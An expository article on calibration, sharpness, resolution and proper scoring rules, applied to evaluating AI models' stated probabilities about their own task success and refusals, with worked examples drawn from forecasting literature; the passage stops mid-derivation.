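# Calibration and Sharpness in Scoring AI Models' Stated Confidence on Safety-Relevant Questions

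## What do calibration and sharpness mean for a stated probability?

A stated probability is a number that a model gives in its output as the chance that something is true or will happen. Some of these numbers bear on safety, such as the chance that an answer is right, that the model could carry out a dangerous task, or that it would refuse a request. Statisticians judge probability forecasts by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how well the probabilities match what happens. For example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Sharpness is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Meteorologists developed much of the method for checking both, and people who test AI systems now need it to check the probabilities that language models state.

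Suppose an evaluator has 100 hazardous tasks, such as steps in a cyberattack, and asks a model before each one how likely it is to complete it. The model answers "20%" every time, then completes 20 of the tasks. Its answers correctly predicted how many tasks it would complete, but they don't show which ones, because all 100 tasks have the same probability. An evaluator who adds a safeguard wherever the probability exceeds some decision threshold therefore can't safeguard only the 20 tasks the model can do. A threshold of 50% would safeguard none of the tasks, and a threshold of 10% would safeguard all of them.

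### How the outcomes become known

Checking a probability takes an outcome. Evaluators collect three kinds of safety-relevant probability, and the outcomes arrive in different ways.

Confidence in an answer is the easiest kind of stated probability to check. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat a response as a reasoning trace, an answer and a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is correct. An automated verifier compares the answer with the known solution and returns 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. Because the solution exists before the question is asked, the outcome is available immediately.

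To score a model's prediction about its own success or behaviour, someone must also have the model act. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. They call this estimate in-advance confidence, as opposed to the after-the-fact confidence a model gives once it has an answer. A model could blur this distinction by solving the task in its hidden reasoning before stating its confidence, so they set the reasoning allowance to zero for these tasks. On longer jobs they asked again after every tool call. The outcome is known once the attempt ends, but people may be unwilling to have a model attempt a hazardous task.

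Refusals work in a similar way, except that the outcome also depends on a labelling rule. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) first asked each model whether it would refuse a request and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings become probabilities only after someone assigns a probability to each point on the scale. Gondil then put the same request to the model in a fresh context and labelled the reply as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Counting partial refusals as refusals turns these four labels into a yes-or-no outcome. A model may refuse one wording of a request and grant another, so Gondil computed a refusal rate for each request across its variants.

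An evaluator scoring forecasts of real events has to wait for the outcomes. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give every question a resolution rule that names the source of the outcome. One question, posed as of July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office's August 13 release settles it. To avoid the wait, they use backtesting, which means posing questions as of a past date after the events have resolved and letting the model search only material published before that date. This works only if the model's training data also stop before the date. Wang, Wang and Deng drop questions whose outcomes they cannot establish. This matters little for growth figures, but it could matter more for safety incidents, where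 the cases that nobody can settle may be the important ones.

### Two strengths of calibration

The base rate is the share of a set of questions on which the event occurs, or on which the answer is right. In the example it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A base-rate forecast gives that same probability for every question, as the model in the example did. Meteorologists call this climatology. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day, for which a climatological forecast might be a smoothed version of the local historical record for July 4. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compare language models on prediction-market questions with a forecast that always gives the observed share of "yes" outcomes, whatever the question. They chose that share over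 a flat 50% because the outcomes were not balanced. This baseline has an advantage over any real forecast, because the exact share is known only afterwards. A model that states the base rate in advance has shown some knowledge of the set as a whole, but not of the individual questions.

For yes-or-no questions, marginal calibration requires only that the average stated probability equal the base rate. The constant forecast of 20% meets this requirement. So would a model that stated 5% for 80 of the 100 tasks and 80% for the other 20, which also averages 20%, even if it assigned the two numbers at random. In that case, about 16 of the 80 tasks given 5% would succeed, and only about 4 of the 20 given 80%. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the gap between the average stated probability and the true success rate, so a model with zero overconfidence by their measure is marginally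 calibrated but may not be calibrated in any stronger sense.

Auto-calibration asks for agreement at each probability separately. Among all the cases that received probability p, the event must occur in a share p, and this must hold for every p that the model uses:

P(event | stated probability = p) = p.

The model that assigned its numbers at random is not auto-calibrated, since tasks in both its 5% and 80% groups succeed 20% of the time. A model that used the same two numbers would be auto-calibrated if it saw 4 successes among the 80 tasks it rated 5% and 16 among the 20 it rated 80%. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) explains the idea using insurance. If prices are auto-calibrated, the customers paying any given price cover their own claims on average. If prices are only marginally calibrated, the insurer breaks even overall, but some groups may be subsidising others.

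Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration, because forecasts that are right on average within each group are also right on average overall. Marginal calibration is the weaker property, but it is popular because it is easy to check. As *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) points out, it compares two simple averages. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a temperature, the forecast is a whole distribution and auto-calibration is very hard to test. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) identify yes-or-no outcomes as the exception, because the forecast is then one number and cases with the same forecast can be grouped.

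Models may use many different numbers, with few cases for each, so evaluators usually group neighbouring probabilities into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over bins in proportion to the number of cases they hold:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|.

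For the model that assigned its numbers at random, the gap is 15 points on 80 tasks and 60 points on 20 tasks, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24. An ECE of zero is the best possible, but it does not guarantee auto-calibration, because errors within a bin can cancel. If 50 tasks given 12% succeed 18% of the time and 50 tasks given 18% succeed 12% of the time, a single bin from 10% to 20% shows no error.

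### Sharpness, resolution and discrimination

Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) puts this distinction at the centre of forecast evaluation. A sharp forecast of a quantity is a narrow distribution, and a sharp forecast on a yes-or-no question is a probability near 0 or 1. A simple measure of sharpness for yes-or-no questions is the average distance from the stated probabilities to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This distance is 0.20 for the constant forecast of 20% and 0.08 for the mixture of 5% and 80%, so the mixture is sharper, even if it gave the probabilities to the wrong tasks. Because sharpness is not a merit by itself, *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) states the aim as maximising sharpness subject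 to calibration, on the basis of the information available.

Resolution measures how far observed frequencies differ from the base rate when cases are grouped by their stated probability. If 4 of 80 tasks in one group succeed and 16 of 20 in the other, the frequencies are 5% and 80%, and the base rate is 20%. The usual measure, the average squared difference, is then 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. If both groups succeed 20% of the time, resolution is zero.

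Resolution doesn't depend on which probability the model states for each group. A model that separates the tasks equally well but states 45% for the 80 hard ones and 55% for the 20 easy ones still has a resolution of 0.09, even though its probabilities are badly off. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, notes on its reference site that a system whose forecasts are wrong can still have resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another. This matters in practice because inaccurate probabilities are easier to fix than poor separation. Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities with a function fitted to past outcomes, could map 45% to 5% and 55% to 80%, but it can't separate hard tasks from easy ones if the model stated 20% for all of them.

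Discrimination measures the same ability, starting from the outcomes. Evaluators usually report it as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is how often a randomly chosen task that the model completed had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen task that it failed, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The constant forecast produces only ties, so it scores 0.5. When the model completes 4 of the 80 tasks given the lower probability and 16 of the 20 given the higher one, the completed task has the higher probability in 76% of pairs and ties in 23%, which gives 0.875. The timid model also scores 0.875, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities.

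### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty, which evaluators then average over questions. The rule is proper if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when it states its true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. Some natural rules are not proper, such as using the distance between the probability and the outcome as the penalty. If a forecaster believes that a task has a 20% chance of success, its expected penalty under this rule is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for stating 20%, but only 0.20 for stating 0%. It therefore gets a better expected score by denying a risk that it believes in. Counting right and wrong calls at a cut-off of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note of the zero-one score, because 1% and 49% get the same score.

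Squaring the distance fixes this problem. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. The forecaster who believes the probability is 20% now expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 20%, 0.1825 for stating 5% and 0.20 for stating 0%. More generally, a forecaster who believes q but states p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster controls only the first term.

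The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives 1% to an event that then occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty, with natural logarithms, is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. At 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

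All these measures can be set side by side for the imaginary models, each facing 100 tasks and completing 20.

| | Constant | Sorting | Random | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 20% for all 100 | 5% for 80, 80% for 20 | 5% for 80, 80% for 20 | 45% for 80, 55% for 20 |
| Successes | 20 of 100 | 4 of 80, 16 of 20 | 16 of 80, 4 of 20 | 4 of 80, 16 of 20 |
| Average stated probability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 47% |
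| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Average distance to 0 or 1 (lower is sharper) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Both proper scores distinguish the constant model from the sorting one, but ECE does not. Both also rank the constant model above the timid one, whose probabilities carry more information about the tasks but are poorly calibrated. A skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the base-rate forecast's score. On the Brier score, the sorting model's skill is 1 − 0.07/0.16, or 56%.

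Published scores use different scales, so comparing them requires checking the scale first. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and their Brier score adds the errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles its size. The forecasting benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which the constant model would score 60 and the sorting model about 74. On multiple-choice questions, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of language models' event forecasts, scores only the confidence given to the selected option, so the event being scored is whether that option is right.

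### Words with two meanings

"Marginal calibration" is easier to misread. Resin and colleagues point out that Marx and co-authors, writing for a machine-learning audience in 2023, use it for what others call class-wise calibration: for each possible class, among the cases where that class was given probability p, it occurs in a share p. With only two classes, this is the same as auto-calibration. The model that assigned its probabilities at random is therefore marginally calibrated in the statisticians' sense but not in Marx and co-authors' sense, so a report that says only "marginal calibration" could mean either the weak property or the strong one.

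"Calibration" has another meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set or range of possible answers. These methods guarantee marginal coverage, meaning that the sets contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90%, averaged over all cases. On 100 questions, covering all 80 easy ones and only 10 of the 20 hard ones meets that target. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, note that work on conformal predictive systems calls marginal coverage "calibration", although it is not directly linked to the other forms of calibration.

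"Sharpness" sometimes means resolution. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define sharpness as the variance of the observed frequency across stated probabilities, which they note others call resolution. By their definition, the timid model is as sharp as the sorting model, and the random model has no sharpness. By Gneiting and colleagues' definition, the random and sorting models are equally sharp, and the timid model is the least sharp.

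Writers who use "sharpness" to describe only the forecasts still disagree about whether a base-rate forecast is sharp. The meteorologists' reference site describes sharpness as a tendency to predict extreme values, and describes climatology, which always forecasts the base rate, as having none. That fits a base rate of 20% or 50%. But if a model completes one hazardous task in a thousand, the base-rate forecast is 0.1%. Measured by distance from 0 or 1, that forecast is very sharp, even though it gives the one task the model completes the same probability as the other 999.

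## What did Gneiting's framework show about forecasting the average?

In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues showed that a forecaster who always states the long-run average can pass the calibration test that statisticians then relied on most. They studied forecasts of quantities such as temperature, wind speed or inflation, where each forecast is a probability distribution instead of a single number. The mathematics is more complex than for yes-or-no questions, but the test's weakness is easy to see because a forecast of the average is wider than one from someone who knows more.

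### How the average passed the standard test

Gneiting and colleagues model forecasting as a game repeated over many rounds. In round t, nature, meaning the process that generates the outcomes, picks a probability distribution G_t. The forecaster picks a distribution F_t, and the outcome x_t is then drawn at random from G_t. The forecaster has no information beyond what G_t already reflects, so the best possible forecast is F_t = G_t. They call a forecaster ideal if this holds in every round. In practice nobody sees G_t, so evaluators have only the forecasts and the outcomes.

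The standard test used the probability integral transform, or PIT:

p_t = F_t(x_t).

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecast gave a 70% chance that the temperature would not exceed 18 degrees, and the temperature was exactly 18 degrees, the PIT value is 0.7. For an ideal forecaster, the outcome has a 70% chance of falling in the lowest 70% of the true distribution, so the PIT value has a 70% chance of being 0.7 or less. The same holds for every number between 0 and 1, so an ideal forecaster's PIT values spread evenly and their histogram is flat. A hump in the middle suggests the forecast distributions are too wide, a U shape suggests they are too narrow, and a slope suggests bias.

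A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecaster is ideal, because forecasters who are far from ideal can also produce one. In 2001, the meteorologist Thomas Hamill published an example in which every forecast was biased but the histogram was still almost flat. Gneiting and colleagues later built a simulation around it.

In each of 10,000 rounds, nature draws a number μ_t from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets G_t = N(μ_t, 1). One can think of μ_t as the current state of the atmosphere, which sums up everything a weather forecaster could know. The outcome is μ_t plus noise that nobody can predict. Each part has a variance of 1, so over all rounds the outcomes follow N(0, 2). Four forecasters take part:

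- The ideal forecaster knows μ_t and states N(μ_t, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ_t and states N(0, 2) every time.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ_t but puts only half the weight on N(μ_t, 1). The other half goes on the same curve shifted by one unit, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster hands each round to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

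All four histograms look flat. The climatological forecaster's is flat because N(0, 2) is the distribution of the outcomes over all rounds, so 70% of the outcomes fall in its lowest 70%, and the same holds for any other percentage. Rounds with a high μ_t give mostly high PIT values and rounds with a low μ_t give mostly low ones, but this pattern isn't visible in the histogram because it pools all the rounds.

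| | Ideal | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Average width of the 90% interval | 3.29 | 4.65 | 3.68 | 3.62 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 1.41 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.52 |

The share of outcomes that fall inside the 90% intervals doesn't distinguish the forecasters either, since all four are within a percentage point of the target. The widths of the intervals do distinguish them, because the climatological forecaster needs an interval of 4.65 units to cover as many outcomes as the ideal forecaster covers with 3.29. Gneiting and colleagues use such widths to measure the sharpness of forecasts of quantities.

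Width alone would reward a forecaster for being recklessly narrow, so they also score the forecasts against the outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities. For any threshold y, the forecast implies a probability F(y) that the outcome will be y or less. That is a forecast on a yes-or-no question, with its own Brier penalty. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds:

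CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy,

where 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome x is at most y and 0 otherwise. The result is in the same units as the quantity, and if the forecaster names a single value instead of a distribution, it is simply the distance between that value and the outcome. On this score the ideal forecaster has a skill of about 28% over the climatological one (1 − 0.56/0.78). The logarithmic score, which for quantities uses the forecast's density at the outcome, puts the four in the same order.

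Gneiting and colleagues admit that the forecasters in their simulation are exaggerated, but they found a similar problem in real data. They compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The simplest method uses the latest wind speed and adds the spread of its own recent errors. Its PIT histogram looked flat. A standard time-series model was visibly less well calibrated, with a humped histogram and 50% intervals that contained 55.6% of the outcomes. Yet its CRPS was better, at 1.12 metres per second against 1.20 for the simplest method, and its 90% intervals were about a metre per second narrower on average. An evaluator choosing between these two by their histograms would have picked the worse one. The best method, which also used readings from two nearby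 weather towers, had a flat histogram, the narrowest intervals and a CRPS of 0.97. Gneiting and colleagues wrote that if they had to reduce their conclusions to one recommendation, it would be to assess sharpness, especially when the aim is to rank forecasters.

### Three kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues split calibration into three conditions to explain what the histogram misses. Each condition must hold on average over a long run of rounds. In the formulas, F_t⁻¹(p) is the value below which the forecast puts probability p, and the arrow means the average approaches the value on the right as the number of rounds T grows.

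Probabilistic calibration is the condition that the PIT histogram checks:

(1/T) Σ G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)) → p, for every p between 0 and 1.

For p = 0.7, the true probability that the outcome falls below the forecast's 70th percentile may be 50% in one round and 90% in the next, as long as it averages 70% across rounds.

Exceedance calibration starts from a threshold instead:

(1/T) Σ G_t⁻¹(F_t(x)) → x, for every x.

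In each round, the forecast gives some probability to outcomes of x or less. The true distribution reaches that same probability at a value that may differ from x, and over many rounds these values must average x.

Marginal calibration compares the average forecast with the average truth:

the limits of (1/T) Σ F_t(x) and (1/T) Σ G_t(x) exist and are equal, for every x.

For yes-or-no questions, this condition means that the average stated probability equals the base rate. Gneiting and colleagues describe it as agreement between the forecast climate and the actual climate.

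The climatological forecaster meets the probabilistic and marginal conditions, which are essentially the same condition for anyone who always gives the same forecast, since that forecast is its own average. It fails the exceedance condition. At a threshold of 2, for example, N(0, 2) gives about a 92% chance of a lower outcome, but nature's distributions reach 92% at 1.41 on average. For any threshold x, they reach the forecast's probability at x/√2 on average instead of at x, because N(0, 2) is too wide for any single round. Evaluators can test the two conditions that the climatological forecaster meets, but not the exceedance condition, which involves the true distributions in a way that Gneiting and colleagues could not translate into a test on outcomes. They were unsure whether any such test exists.

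A forecaster can meet the marginal condition even while reading the evidence backwards. The sign-biased forecaster knows μ_t but states N(−μ_t, 1), which in weather terms means forecasting cold whenever the signs point to heat. Because μ_t is positive as often as negative, the forecasts still average out to N(0, 2). The errors in the exceedance condition also cancel. The fault shows up only in the PIT histogram, which has a pronounced U shape. By a short calculation, the 90% intervals would contain only about 54% of outcomes.

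The unfocused forecaster is probabilistically calibrated but fails the other two conditions. Hamill's forecaster fails all three, but it misses probabilistic calibration by at most 0.0032, too little to show up in a histogram. Gneiting and colleagues found an example for each of the eight combinations of passing and failing, so none of the conditions follows from the other two.

### The sharpness principle

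Sharpness might distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one if calibration can't. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration gives the same result as ideal forecasting. They called this the sharpness principle and deliberately stated it loosely, because they didn't know how strict the calibration had to be. The principle could mean that only the ideal forecaster meets a strict enough form of calibration, or, more weakly, that every sufficiently calibrated forecaster makes forecasts at least as spread out as the ideal one's. If even the weaker claim were false, an evaluator who picked the sharpest of several calibrated forecasters might be rewarding false confidence.

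A forecaster can meet any one of the three conditions and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues remark that this is evidently possible for marginal calibration, and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives an example that came from Gneiting. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 in every round. A forecaster divides this range into ten equal parts, picks one at random each time, and declares that the outcome will certainly fall in it. The forecasts average out to the uniform distribution, so they are marginally calibrated. Each is a tenth as wide as the ideal forecast, but they are wrong nine times out of ten. The model that assigned its 5% and 80% to tasks at random had the same fault. For exceedance calibration, Machete uses two rounds with the same uniform truth. The forecaster is certain that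 the outcome will fall in the lower half in one round and in the upper half in the other. These forecasts meet the condition and have a quarter of the ideal forecaster's variance.

The counterexample for probabilistic calibration, from the 2007 paper, is less obvious but also needs only two rounds. For example, suppose nature's distributions are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first round and 1/4 in the second. In the first round, the forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1/2. In the second, the forecaster states the same mixture shrunk to half its width.

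| | Variance of the truth | Variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Round 2 | 0.0625 | 0.156 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The forecast is too narrow in the first round and too wide in the second. The two errors cancel exactly in the PIT histogram, so the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated. It is also sharper, on average, than the ideal forecaster.

This question is easy to get wrong. In *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, Pal (2009) offered a proof that a probabilistically calibrated forecaster can never be sharper on average than the ideal one, but the 2007 counterexample had already disproved that claim. Machete reports that Pal published a counterexample a year later.

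Gneiting and colleagues could prove the weaker claim only for forecasters who give the same forecast every time. If such a forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, the variance of the forecast is at least the average variance of the true distributions, and the two are equal only if all the true distributions have the same mean. In the simulation, the climatological forecast has variance 2 and the true distributions have variance 1. The difference is the variance of μ_t, the true mean, which the climatological forecaster doesn't know. They left open whether a forecaster whose forecasts vary could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster.

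### A proof under auto-calibration

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, traced the trouble to the definitions. The three conditions average over all rounds, so errors in some rounds can offset errors in others. Tsyplakov's remedy was to require auto-calibration, which for a quantity means that the outcomes follow F in the rounds where the forecaster states F:

P(outcome ≤ x | forecast F) = F(x), for every x.

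This excludes the sign-biased forecaster, because the outcomes follow N(1, 1) in the rounds where that forecaster states N(−1, 1). It also excludes Hamill's forecaster and the one who picks a tenth of the range at random. It doesn't exclude the climatological forecaster, who always states N(0, 2), because the outcomes follow N(0, 2).

The sharpness principle then has a short proof. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty under a proper scoring rule when the forecaster states F and the outcome follows G. When an auto-calibrated forecaster states F, the outcomes follow F, so the expected penalty is S(F, F), which depends only on the forecast and measures its spread. For the logarithmic score, S(F, F) is the entropy of F, a standard measure of uncertainty. An auto-calibrated forecaster's average penalty is therefore the average spread of their forecasts, so among these forecasters, the sharper one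 has the better expected score. Because the scoring rule is proper, no forecaster with the same information can have a better expected score than the ideal one. The ideal forecaster must therefore be the sharpest of the auto-calibrated ones.

Tsyplakov uses "ideal" in a slightly different sense. A forecaster is ideal relative to a given body of information if the forecast is the correct distribution given that information. The climatological forecaster is therefore also ideal, relative to having no information about the individual round. This forecaster makes no mistakes with the information they have, but they have very little, so their forecast is not very sharp.

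The principle is true, but Tsyplakov doubted that it was much use in practice. Perfect auto-calibration is hard to achieve and may be impossible, and the proof doesn't cover forecasters who fall a little short of it. A proper scoring rule already balances calibration against sharpness, so an evaluator can rank forecasters by their average scores without checking either property first.

Proper scoring rules measure spread in different ways, so two rules may rank the same pair of auto-calibrated forecasters differently, as Strähl and Ziegel (2017) point out in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They also describe a case in which all the rules must give the same ranking. Suppose the rounds are grouped by both forecasters' forecasts together. If the outcomes in every group still follow the first forecaster's distribution, that forecaster has made full use of the information in the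 other's forecasts, and scores better under every strictly proper rule unless the two forecasts are the same. In the 2007 simulation, the ideal forecaster passes this check against the climatological one. The climatological forecaster fails it against the ideal one, because in the rounds where the ideal forecaster states N(1, 1), the outcomes don't follow N(0, 2). A calibration check can therefore detect a forecast of the average, but only when someone better informed has made forecasts for the same rounds.

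### Is sharpness needed at all?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, thought the 2007 simulation was a poor basis for the argument. Its rounds are independent, whereas most economic forecasts concern a series, such as inflation, in which each value depends on earlier ones. A forecaster who ignores useful history in such a series makes errors that follow a pattern. If inflation stays high for a year, a forecaster who keeps stating the long-run average will get one high PIT value after another. The histogram might still be flat in the long run, but the values would not be independent. Many statisticians already tested for independence as well as flatness. Mitchell and Wallis concluded that existing methods were sufficient and that evaluators did not need a separate criterion of sharpness.

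Their evidence was a simulation of their own. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes it and reports results from an extended version. Each value in the series depends on the previous two:

Y_t = φ₁Y_{t−1} + φ₂Y_{t−2} + noise.

One forecaster uses only the latest value and another uses only the value before it. Both state the correct distribution given what they use, so both have flat PIT histograms. Wallis then applied a joint test of flatness and independence to 500 simulated series of 150 values each. In one version, φ₁ is 0 and φ₂ is 0.95, so by itself the latest value does not help predict the next. The forecaster who uses only that value therefore states the long-run distribution every time, with a variance of 10.26, compared with 1 for the ideal forecaster. The test rejected this forecaster in 99% of the series, so it can detect a forecast of the average when values depend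 strongly on earlier ones.

It did much worse when the pattern was weak. With φ₁ at 0.15 and φ₂ at 0.2, it rejected the two forecasters in only 17% and 30% of the series. Failing to reject them would have mattered little, though, because their variances were within 4% of the ideal forecaster's.

Tsyplakov agreed that a series' own history matters for judging calibration, but objected that flat and independent PIT values prove a forecaster ideal only if the forecasts are based on that history alone. When other information is available, a forecaster can ignore it without leaving a pattern in the PIT values. In the 2007 simulation, for example, the values of μ_t are unrelated from one round to the next, so the climatological forecaster's PIT values are both flat and independent, and a test for independence cannot detect that the forecaster ignored μ_t. A set of test questions for an AI model,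 like the 100 hazardous tasks, seems closer to this simulation than to a series of inflation figures, because the questions usually come in no particular order.

Tsyplakov also built a series in which the only relevant data are its own past values, yet the usual tests fail to detect that a forecast could be improved. Each value depends on the previous one through a function so complicated that the series looks like pure noise. A forecaster who always states N(0, 1) passes the ordinary PIT tests. One who knows the function can state a distribution with a far smaller variance, and comparing their average scores immediately reveals the difference. Tsyplakov calls the example somewhat artificial, and it is hard to imagine a real series like it. But it shows that the tests detect only the patterns they are designed to detect, while a proper score reflects any improvement in the forecasts.

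The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. Tsyplakov agreed with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate criterion of sharpness is somewhat excessive, because proper scores already include it. Mitchell and Wallis used the logarithmic score to compare forecasters, and Gneiting and colleagues had recommended proper scores from the start. The critics did not show that calibration tests are enough without scores.

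### From sharpness to resolution

Since real forecasters are rarely auto-calibrated, a principle that covers only auto-calibrated forecasts leaves out most of the cases that evaluators face. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extends it to all forecasts by replacing sharpness with resolution. The starting point is a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 for yes-or-no forecasts, and which Pohle proves for proper scoring rules in general:

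expected penalty = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the expected penalty for the best constant forecast, so it depends only on the outcomes. Resolution is how much of that penalty a forecaster could avoid by making perfect use of the information in their own forecasts. Miscalibration is the extra penalty for using that information imperfectly, and it is zero for an auto-calibrated forecaster. Good forecasting therefore means raising resolution and lowering miscalibration, which Pohle calls the calibration-resolution principle. When miscalibration is zero, raising resolution is the same as raising sharpness, so the sharpness principle is a special case.

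Pohle calculates the terms for forecasters like those in the 2007 simulation. In the simplest version, each forecaster states only a mean, and the penalty is the squared error. The uncertainty term is then the variance of the outcomes, which is 2.

| | Stated mean | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ideal | μ_t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
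| Sign-biased | −μ_t | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The sign-biased forecaster has by far the worst score but as much resolution as the ideal one, and anyone who noticed the reversed sign could correct it and recover the ideal forecasts. No such correction would improve the climatological forecasts. Measuring sharpness wouldn't reveal the reversal, because when the forecasters state whole distributions, the sign-biased forecaster's are exactly as sharp as the ideal forecaster's.

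The formula also covers a choice that the sharpness principle can't address. Suppose a forecaster sees μ_t only through a noisy measurement, with noise of variance v, and states the measurement as if it were exact. The expected penalty is 1 + v. If v is 2, the penalty is 3, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the measurement and state the average, which has a penalty of 2. The measurement is still informative, but its resolution of 1/3 is smaller than the miscalibration of 4/3. Stating a third of the measured value removes the miscalibration and lowers the penalty to about 1.67, which beats the average. Pohle's formula gives the recalibrated forecast a penalty of 1 + v/(1 + v), which is below 2 however large the noise is. Like the timid model that stated 45% and 55%, the uncorrected forecaster scores worse than the average but is the more useful source if someone has enough past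 outcomes to correct the forecasts.

However, resolution is harder to measure than sharpness. An evaluator can calculate sharpness from the forecasts alone, but to estimate resolution they must find out how the outcomes are distributed after each different forecast. Pohle does this for forecasts of a single number, such as the mean of next quarter's inflation, but considers it very difficult when the forecast is a whole distribution, because few such forecasts are alike. Sharpness therefore remains useful in practice for forecasts of quantities.

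## What changes when every question has a yes-or-no answer?

Whether a model will complete a task or refuse a request is a yes-or-no question, so the forecast is one probability instead of a distribution over many values. Several calibration conditions that differ for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or inflation therefore become the same condition. The base-rate forecast also meets that condition, so a stricter calibration test doesn't rule out that forecast.

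Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. It has an 80% chance of completing each of 200 easy tasks and a 5% chance of completing each of 800 hard ones. It should complete about 160 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, so the base rate is 20%. Four forecasters state a probability for every task:

- The base-rate forecaster always states 20%.
- The ideal forecaster can tell which tasks are easy, and states 80% for them and 5% for the others.
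- The random-certainty forecaster picks 200 tasks at random, states 100% for them and states 0% for the others.
- The biased forecaster can also tell which tasks are easy but is always 15 points too high, stating 95% for them and 20% for the others.

### Why most kinds of calibration become one

For quantities, the PIT histogram can be flat even if the forecasts are wrong, because errors in different rounds can cancel. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a flat histogram guarantees auto-calibration for such questions.

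A yes-or-no outcome has only two values, so the PIT needs some added randomness to produce an even spread. If the forecaster states p and the event occurs, the PIT value is a random number between 0 and p. If the event doesn't occur, it is a random number between p and 1. Suppose the event occurs in a share q of the cases where the forecaster states p. The histogram for those cases has a height of q/p to the left of p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) to the right. The difference between the two heights is

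(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

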